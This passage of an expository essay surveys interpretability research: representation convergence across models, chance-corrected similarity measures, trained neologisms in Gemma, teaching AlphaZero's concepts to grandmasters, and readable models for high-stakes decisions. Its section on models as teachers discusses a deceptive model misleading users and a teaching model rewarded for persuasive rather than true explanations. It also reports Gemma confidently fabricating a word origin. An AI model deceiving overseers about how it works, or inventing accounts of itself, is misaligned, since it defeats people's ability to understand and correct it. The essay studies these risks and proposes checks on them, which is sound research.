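Two models' embeddings cannot be compared number by number, because the lists may differ in length and no position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Researchers compare relations between items instead. The measure Huh and colleagues chose, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, finds the k items closest to each item in both models and counts how many appear on both lists. For n items and models A and B,

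overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in model A. The score runs from 0 to 1.

A simplified example has five items and k = 2, and each model gives every item a single number. An image model places dog at 0, wolf at 1, cat at 3, car at 10 and bus at 12. A language model places dog at 0, cat at 1, wolf at 4, car at 10 and bus at 11.

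| Item | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| car | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 |
| bus | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8. The distance between dog and wolf is 1 in the image model and 4 in the language model, but this difference doesn't affect the overlap. Neither does the order within each list.

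Huh and colleagues first applied the measure to 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved more of 19 test tasks shared more neighbours with each other. To compare pictures with text, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether the neighbours of an image matched the neighbours of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

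The highest agreement was only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with much left to explain. They also gave a reason why models may look alike that has less to do with a shared underlying reality: developers often set out to imitate human reasoning and use much the same hardware.

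### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to match their embeddings using geometry alone, as Huh and colleagues had suggested. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, starts with one set of embeddings from model A and another from model B. The sets come from different texts, so the method never has embeddings of the same text from both models.

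The method trains small networks to carry embeddings from either model into a common space and out again. Training pushes the networks to make translated embeddings indistinguishable from model B's own, to return an embedding to where it started when it is translated from A to B and back, and to keep similar items similar. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the embeddings model B would have produced for the same text. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.) The translated embeddings also revealed information about the underlying documents, which is a security problem for companies that store embeddings and assume nobody can read them.

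Matching the two spaces without paired examples would fail if their arrangements had nothing in common, so its success is good evidence that text models share structure. It is weaker evidence that this structure reflects reality, because the models learned from broadly similar writing. The trained networks can also stretch and bend one space to fit the other, so the distances in the original spaces may not have agreed.

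### How much similarity is chance?

In the five-item example, an overlap of 0.8 sounds impressive until you work out what unrelated models would score. Each of an item's k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the average overlap is also

k / (n − 1)

With k = 2 and n = 5, the chance level is 0.5. With Huh and colleagues' 1,024 images and k = 10, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. Their score of 0.16 is therefore low on the full scale but about sixteen times the chance level for a single comparison.

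In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that chance is a much bigger problem for other similarity measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Its chance level grows with a model's width, the number of values in each activation.

To see why, suppose two models assign n items unrelated lists of d random numbers. Any position in the first model's lists will correlate slightly with any position in the second's by chance, with an average squared correlation of about 1/(n − 1). CKA in its usual linear form adds up these squares over all d × d pairs of positions. Squares are never negative, so the chance correlations cannot cancel out, and the sum is about d²/(n − 1). The scaling that keeps CKA between 0 and 1 divides this by roughly d, which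 leaves a chance level of about d/n when d is small compared with n. For 1,024 items and 100 numbers per item, that is about 0.1. If the lists get longer while the number of items stays fixed, the score approaches 1 however little the models have in common. Neighbour overlap avoids this because k stays the same however long the lists are.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model produces 768 scores, any of which could be high by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their similarity scores could rise with size even if the models were not converging.

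### The shuffling test

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by breaking the link between the two models' items. They keep the image embeddings in place, shuffle the captions so that each image gets the wrong one, and compute the score again. After several hundred shuffles, they know what scores the two models produce when there is no real correspondence. They set a threshold τ that such scores exceed at most 5% of the time, and compute the chance-corrected similarity as

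max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible one. If τ is 0.6, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.25, and anything up to 0.6 becomes 0. To deal with depth, they apply the same shuffle to all layers and take the highest score each time, so the shuffled scores benefit from the same search.

The five-item example fails this test. Of the 120 ways to order five items, 16 (about 13%) give an overlap of at least 0.8, so a score that high is not convincing evidence of agreement with so few items.

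Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of images and captions using 204 pairs of vision and language models. For several similarity measures, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability, where 1 would be a perfect trend.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, original scores | Correlation with ability, chance-corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
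| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The growth of CKA with ability mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained. The original trend in neighbour overlap, the measure Huh and colleagues had relied on for their main results, hardly changed.

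There was less evidence for shared distances. When a version of CKA that responds to exact distances between very close items was corrected, its scores fell from near 1 to near 0. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker claim that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement, since two models with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours.

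*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported alignment may reflect a growing supply of spurious correlations. The shuffling correction accounts for accidental matches between unrelated items, but it cannot remove regularities that pictures and captions share because of how people choose and describe photographs. Models could agree because of those regularities too.

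### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared local relations with global distances, so their comparison varied both the scale (local or global) and the kind of measure (relations or distances). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two. To measure global structure without comparing the distances themselves, it used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. In the five-item example, the image model's tree links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–bus, while the language model's links dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–car and car–bus. Two of the four links match, which gives a score of 0.5.

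Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the overlap between trees stayed above chance after correction and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You et al. concluded that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree itself is partly local, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

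They then gave less credit to a shared link the more its length differed between the two models:

weight = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ )

Here D_A and D_B are the lengths of the link after rescaling each model's distances, and τ (not the threshold above) sets how much disagreement is acceptable. At τ = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39.2% of its original score and tree overlap kept 34.9%. At τ = 0.01, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%.

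The standard behind the last two figures is very strict, so they are less damaging than they look. At τ = 0.01, a link whose length differs by 1% loses almost two-thirds of its credit. You and colleagues point out that scores had to fall as the requirement tightened. Their more informative finding is that the improvement with model size also faded, for both neighbours and trees. They found the same pattern with a different distance measure and with videos instead of photographs.

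The two corrections weaken the hypothesis but leave it useful. As models improve, they become more alike in which concepts they place near each other, such as wolf and dog, but not in how similar they make those concepts. They may also share some of the wider links between groups. Shared groupings might be enough for communication, since people can talk about dogs without agreeing on how similar dogs are to wolves. However, both studies used language models from families released in 2022 and 2023, so neither shows whether the trend continues in current systems.

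### Similar inputs, different answers

Models could share a representation of a question and still work out the answer differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could use the activations to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this "decision" point and 0.274 after it. The gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models.

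Usama and Chang concluded that models agree on how to encode a problem but not on how to reason about it. They used CKA without chance correction, so neither number is reliable as an absolute value. Width alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because both numbers come from the same models and problems. But late layers also prepare each model's output in its own vocabulary, which could reduce similarity even between models that reason alike. Another comparison in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

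They also found that models resembled each other more on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830). If models become similar by representing the world correctly, one would expect more similarity on the problems they get right. Mathematics did fit this expectation, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic.

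The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis is that untrained models, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, and they also shared more neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). All these models read the same text and have similar designs, which may be enough to make their activations alike before training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but it similarly considers models and their capacity unlikely to explain it alone, because a representation also depends on the input data.

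Similarity between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either has learned how the world is organised. This problem affects the comparison between images and captions less, because a vision model and a language model receive entirely different inputs. However, that comparison also shows the least agreement, with the two models sharing fewer than two neighbours in ten.

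## The view that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts

Models may converge with one another but not with people. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. On this view, some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and those that seem shared differ on closer inspection. For example, a model's concept of positive sentiment or good computer code is probably not quite what people mean by those phrases.

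On this view, understanding and controlling a model are both communication problems. People who lack a word for something they need to discuss usually coin one, and Hewitt and colleagues propose doing the same with machines. Each new word, or neologism, would stand for either a human concept the model should learn or a machine concept people should learn.

### What a new word is supposed to do

The most obvious obstacle is that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, astonished commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern for which Go players had no concept. A name would let players refer to such a pattern without describing it each time. Hewitt and colleagues concede that naming a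 concept is not the same as understanding it. The concept also has to fall within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described as the space between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

People also have to decide how much detail to communicate. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is exact but teaches people nothing, as with the digit recogniser. A statement such as "AlphaZero will give up material for a better position" is easy to grasp but too vague to predict a move. Hewitt and colleagues point out that successful words tend to fall in between, because speakers rarely need a word that fits only one situation and learn little from a word that fits everything. Natural languages end up with such words because many speakers try out new ones and drop most of them. A researcher who adds a word to a model skips that process, so the new word could easily be too narrow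 or too broad.

Confirmation bias is another problem, because researchers like to find concepts in networks that resemble human ones. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit whose value tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet understood. The label is easy to add, but it only helps researchers who go on to look for the differences.

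People can also combine new words with ordinary ones. If a machine's idea of a good answer, good_M, matched the human one except that it favoured length, a user could ask for answers that are "good_M but short" and easily check the result.

### Objections to the proposal

Hewitt and colleagues reply to four rival positions, including the convergence hypothesis, which holds that the gap will close by itself as models grow. They answer that people will never be able to reason about adversarial examples, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap. The point about adversarial examples is fair, since networks of different designs can share a weakness that people don't have. Superhuman ability is weaker evidence, because a machine can also outperform people by calculating further with familiar concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge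 in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations of AlphaZero, a superhuman program trained without any human games.

Others hold that existing words are enough because a long description can capture any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but consider it too clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for short names, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. "House" is also convenient because its users already know what houses are, whereas someone would have to use existing words or examples to explain a new word for an unfamiliar machine concept.

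Some researchers would rather map all of a model's features and circuits, the connected parts that carry out particular functions. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this becomes impractical for large models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without really understanding the worm. The comparison is a little unfair, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of how neurons affect one another, whereas researchers can read and change every weight in a model they have access to. The objection about size is more convincing, because a complete map may be no easier for people to understand than the weights themselves.

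The last position treats abstraction as a loss and an exact mechanical account as the ideal. Hewitt and colleagues respond that nobody would study a model atom by atom, so researchers have to choose some level of abstraction. They are right, but that doesn't make words the best level for every purpose. An engineer who needs to rule out a rare failure will want more detail than a word can convey. The approaches are compatible, since researchers can name a mechanism once they have found it.

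### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves and replies.

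Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and they assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find difficult positions, they compared two versions of AlphaZero of different strength and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. For each one, the search provides the line of play AlphaZero chose and other lines it judged worse. If a concept motivated the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. They therefore look for a list of numbers v such that

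v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

where z_t⁺ is the activation after t steps of the chosen line and z_t⁻ is the activation after t steps of a worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

Suppose an activation is (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) on the chosen line and (0.2, 0.7, 0.3) on the worse one. The list v = (1, 0, 0) gives 0.9 against 0.2 and passes, while (0, 1, 0) gives 0.4 against 0.7 and fails. Among the lists that pass, the method takes the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of them at zero. A list of all zeros would also pass, so the software presumably requires some minimum difference. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

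This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. To find out which were teachable, Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted each concept and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They kept only the concepts for which the student agreed with the finished program's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions, which ruled out 97.6% of them. They then trained the student on some of the remaining concepts' positions and tested it on the rest. The student learned much more from training on these positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games, so the positions seem to share something that a learner can pick up.

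The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 and the human games 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. A concept counted as novel if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This test removed another 27.1% of the concepts. It is indirect because it depends on what turns up in human games and how AlphaZero's network encodes it, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could count as novel.

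### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

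| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

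All four players improved, but the study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the typical chance variation in such an average) of 0.12. That error looks too low, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. At that minimum, the gain would still be hard to explain by chance, but by a much smaller margin than at the published 0.12.

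Schut and colleagues do not describe a control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The players may have learned only that the strange-looking move was often right, a possibility that Schut and colleagues mention but consider less of a problem with top players, who look for such moves anyway. The scores may also understate what the players learned. In a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues report that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

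It is also unclear how foreign the concepts were. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For instance, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between sides of the board. A concept that looks unique to the machine may therefore be an unfamiliar combination of human ones.

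The researchers could hardly put the concepts into words. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term, but they taught the grandmasters with examples, without using any new terms. The study supports the premise that a machine can have useful knowledge that experts lack but can learn, though it doesn't show that they need a new word to learn it.

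### Training a single word

Hewitt and colleagues tried out new words on a small scale in their position paper. A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested them more thoroughly with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

They freeze all of the model's weights and add one token to its vocabulary, copying its initial embedding from an existing word unrelated to the concept, such as "single". To teach the model a word for flattering answers, they take 700 questions and add the request "Give me a … answer" to each, with the new token in the gap. They pair every question with a flattering answer, written by a stronger model, and an answer in Gemma's usual style. Gradient descent then adjusts the new embedding to make the flattering answer more probable and the usual one less probable. Because the original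 weights stay frozen, the model works exactly as before when a prompt does not contain the new word.

Next, they ask the model what the word means. The training data contained no definitions, so a correct reply would mean that the model can put into English what it has picked up from examples. But the reply could also be invented. The researchers therefore replace the new word in the prompt with the model's synonym or description and check whether the behaviour returns. They call this substitution test "plug-in evaluation" and score it as

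gap closed = (score with the substitute − usual score) / (target score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A substitute that reduced the average to 22 sentences would close about 50% of the gap (20.9 / 41.7).

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
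| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A single embedding produced most of these behaviours almost in full, with long answers the main exception. The 83% for long descriptions is more remarkable, because it suggests that Gemma could explain most of what it had learned. But Gemma had help with these descriptions. It answered twelve questions about each word, with the researchers supplying the opening of every answer, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. Gemini may have responded to Gemma's style as well as its content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the "like" concept, where Gemma's answers may have been full of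 the word.

A description can also pass the substitution test by triggering the behaviour being scored, even if it misstates what the model learned. The training answers for the "wrong answers" concept contained factual mistakes and other flaws, but the description specifies random words, strings of characters and cut-off sentences. Such replies would get a high score for wrongness, which may be how the description reached 127%.

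Many of the synonyms seem to come from the word whose embedding the researchers copied. For the "like" concept, which started from "single", Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none closed more than 5% of the gap. For the short-answer concept, which started from "accurate", it offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These replies are therefore probably better evidence of the new word's starting point than of what it had come to mean.

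### When ordinary words do as well

All seven concepts already have ordinary English descriptions, so a user could have asked for flattery or a short answer. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

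Plain English does sometimes fail to control a model. In the position paper, an earlier Gemma model never complied when a prompt asked it to ensure that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. When a trained word replaced "ensure", many more answers had the right length. Gemma also favoured 5 and 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A word trained for variety made its guesses much more varied. These words gave users more control over the model, but people learned no new concepts from them, because they already understood length and variety.

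Words for a machine's own concepts would be a better test of the proposal. The position paper describes one such word, which was trained on Gemma's ratings of its own answers to stand for whatever Gemma rates as good. A request for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense produced effusive language, and a request for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. This shows that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but people could also have learned that by reading the ratings.

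The later paper has a more interesting case because no ordinary word covers the concept. It trains a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. When the prompt used the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this standard, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. But 72% met it when the prompt used a word trained at the same time for short answers, so the concept may overlap with brevity. It can't be only brevity, because just 4% of answers were short when the researchers asked for ones that were both probable and full of numbers. The researchers did not test whether people could learn to recognise such answers.

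### A "lack" answer

The substitution test grew out of an informal experiment. The researchers had trained a word for one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma made up the claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence" and "lack". In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers say they first thought "lack" was a failure because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise".

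They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", and its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The same request cut the median reply from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. According to the blog post, asking for a "lack" answer matched the clipped tone of the training answers better than asking for a single sentence.

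Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms, because they work as synonyms for models although people see no link between them. Not every odd word has this effect. "Record", another synonym Gemma gave for the one-sentence concept, left its replies at 42.8 sentences. But the researchers relied on their own judgment of which links people would miss. They count "unrivaled" as a machine-only synonym for flattery, although many people would find the connection natural. Some people might also guess that a speaker who asked for "a lack answer" wanted a meagre one. A fair test would give people the same requests and compare their answers with the models'.

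The word "lack" spread further than the hidden preference for owls, which generally did not pass between unrelated models. But Gemma and Gemini are both Google models and may have learned from similar data, so the word may work less well on other companies' models.

### What a shared language would require

If machine-only synonyms are common, people and models can use the same English word to mean different things without anyone noticing. An instruction that seems harmless to the person who wrote it might have side effects, and a reviewer might reject a model's description of itself because it sounds odd, even though it works. This supports the claim that human and machine concepts can differ even where they appear to overlap. It also suggests that existing vocabulary is more useful than the position paper's title implies, since "lack" is already an English word and a test was enough to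 reveal its other use.

The meaning of a trained neologism lies in an embedding, a list of numbers that fits one frozen model and that a model of a different design can't use. People can't read the embedding either, so they have to learn the word from the model's answers. Larger models may not need a trained embedding. When the researchers defined five of the concepts through ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, while Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. Teaching by example is closer to how people teach each other a word, and the same examples could be given to any sufficiently capable model.

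A language also has to let its speakers combine words. After training on varied phrasings, Gemma could often follow two new words at once or a new word preceded by "not". Park and colleagues had less success. Combining their words for short and child-friendly answers reduced the share of the gap closed for child-friendliness from 69.2% to 23.4%. When asked to explain the child-friendly word, their model also made up words such as "poornessily", which they suggest were failed attempts to write the new token.

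The main gap in the evidence is whether new words help people understand machines. The grandmasters learned something from a machine without a new word, and the words Gemma learned were not taught to people. To test this, researchers could name a machine concept, teach the name to one group, teach another group with examples alone, and compare how well the groups predict what the machine will do.

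### The model as teacher

A language model can adapt its explanations to each learner, whereas a word or a set of puzzles is the same for everyone. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability to help people understand the model itself. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a conversation over several turns, tracking what the user knows and misunderstands to help them form a better picture of the model. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the system's internal parts.

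They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, so it introduces a machine concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles about it and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, saw fixed lines of play and could not ask how AlphaZero would have replied to moves they chose themselves, although Schut and colleagues suggest adding this ability in future work.

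Such lessons would be hard to evaluate because each student's replies shape the teaching, so no two lessons are the same. They also depend on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model and recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high. They argue for developing the approach while most models are still largely cooperative.

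A model that tracks what a student believes is also well placed to persuade. It can offer the account that best fits the student's expectations, whether or not that account describes how the model works. It could do this without any intention to deceive. If developers trained a teaching model on student satisfaction, they would reward convincing explanations along with true ones. Gemma's reply about the one-sentence word is a small example, since it gave a synonym that worked and a Greek origin that it had made up, and both sounded equally confident.

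Kim and colleagues suggest a safeguard for researchers who have access to the model's internals. The researchers could alter parts of the network during the conversation, ask the model to explain what changed, and compare its explanation with what they did. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with that evidence. Students without such access could still try new problems after the lesson, as the grandmasters did. If their predictions of the model's behaviour don't improve, the lesson was only persuasive. The problems would have to test more than one kind of behaviour, or an account as inaccurate as Gemma's description of wrong answers could still pass.

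## Views on trust: readable models, tested performance, or useful communication

Hospitals, courts and banks already use models whose patterns nobody can read. A judge who is given a risk score can't wait for researchers to name the concepts the model has learned, and needs another basis for deciding whether to rely on the score. One proposal is to use only models that people can read. Another is to test a model thoroughly and rely on it if it does well. A third view is that trust depends on communication, and that people need answers they can question and use but don't need to see inside the model.

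### An explanation is a second model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about parole or medical treatment call for readable models. Many developers instead keep the black box and add an explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. Call the black box f and the explanation e. If e(x) = f(x) for every case x, nobody needs the black box, because e gives the same answers and people can read it. Anyone who still needs f must therefore have an explanation that is wrong somewhere:

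e(x) ≠ f(x) for some x

An explanation model that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. A judge could catch these disagreements by comparing the two models' outputs for a defendant. But the models can also give the same output for different reasons, and comparing outputs does not reveal that.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race, which is correlated with age and criminal history, could improve the fit of a linear model even if COMPAS never used it. This objection answers only the charge that COMPAS uses race as an input, and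 a score can treat groups unequally without doing so.

Some accurate explanations are too incomplete to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

Rudin's proof applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan", can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access can check it by rerunning the application with the lower debt. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people combine a score with other information. The COMPAS score, for example, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, but some may not know that the score leaves it out.

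### The asthma pattern

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature much like the spam filter.

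Another program in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. A model that had learned this pattern might recommend treating asthmatics at home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

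The project team assumed that the neural networks had also learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The team knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women might also have received faster treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but in a single weight that anyone could change.

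Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a generalised additive model. Such a model replaces each weight with a curve and can add a few terms for pairs of features:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a graph a doctor can look at. A starting value of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. For a patient with both, whose other terms cancel out, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. If asthma subtracted 0.3 (an invented figure), the risk would fall to 24%, and deleting the asthma graph would bring it back to 30% without changing the other terms.

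The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason, although nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate that way.

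Caruana and colleagues found that the additive models were no less accurate than random forests and boosted trees, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read. They made the same comparison on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
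| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The second model is much harder to read because it has 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers show the six terms that raise the risk most, and they concede that these are not a complete explanation. Burrell's warning about short lists of spam words also applies here.

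Reading the pneumonia model also worked only because the readers already knew that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that matched what doctors expected would probably have gone unnoticed. The graphs showed only that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and people had to work out why.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's other main example is a model for predicting rearrest, fitted to data from Broward County, Florida:

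1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
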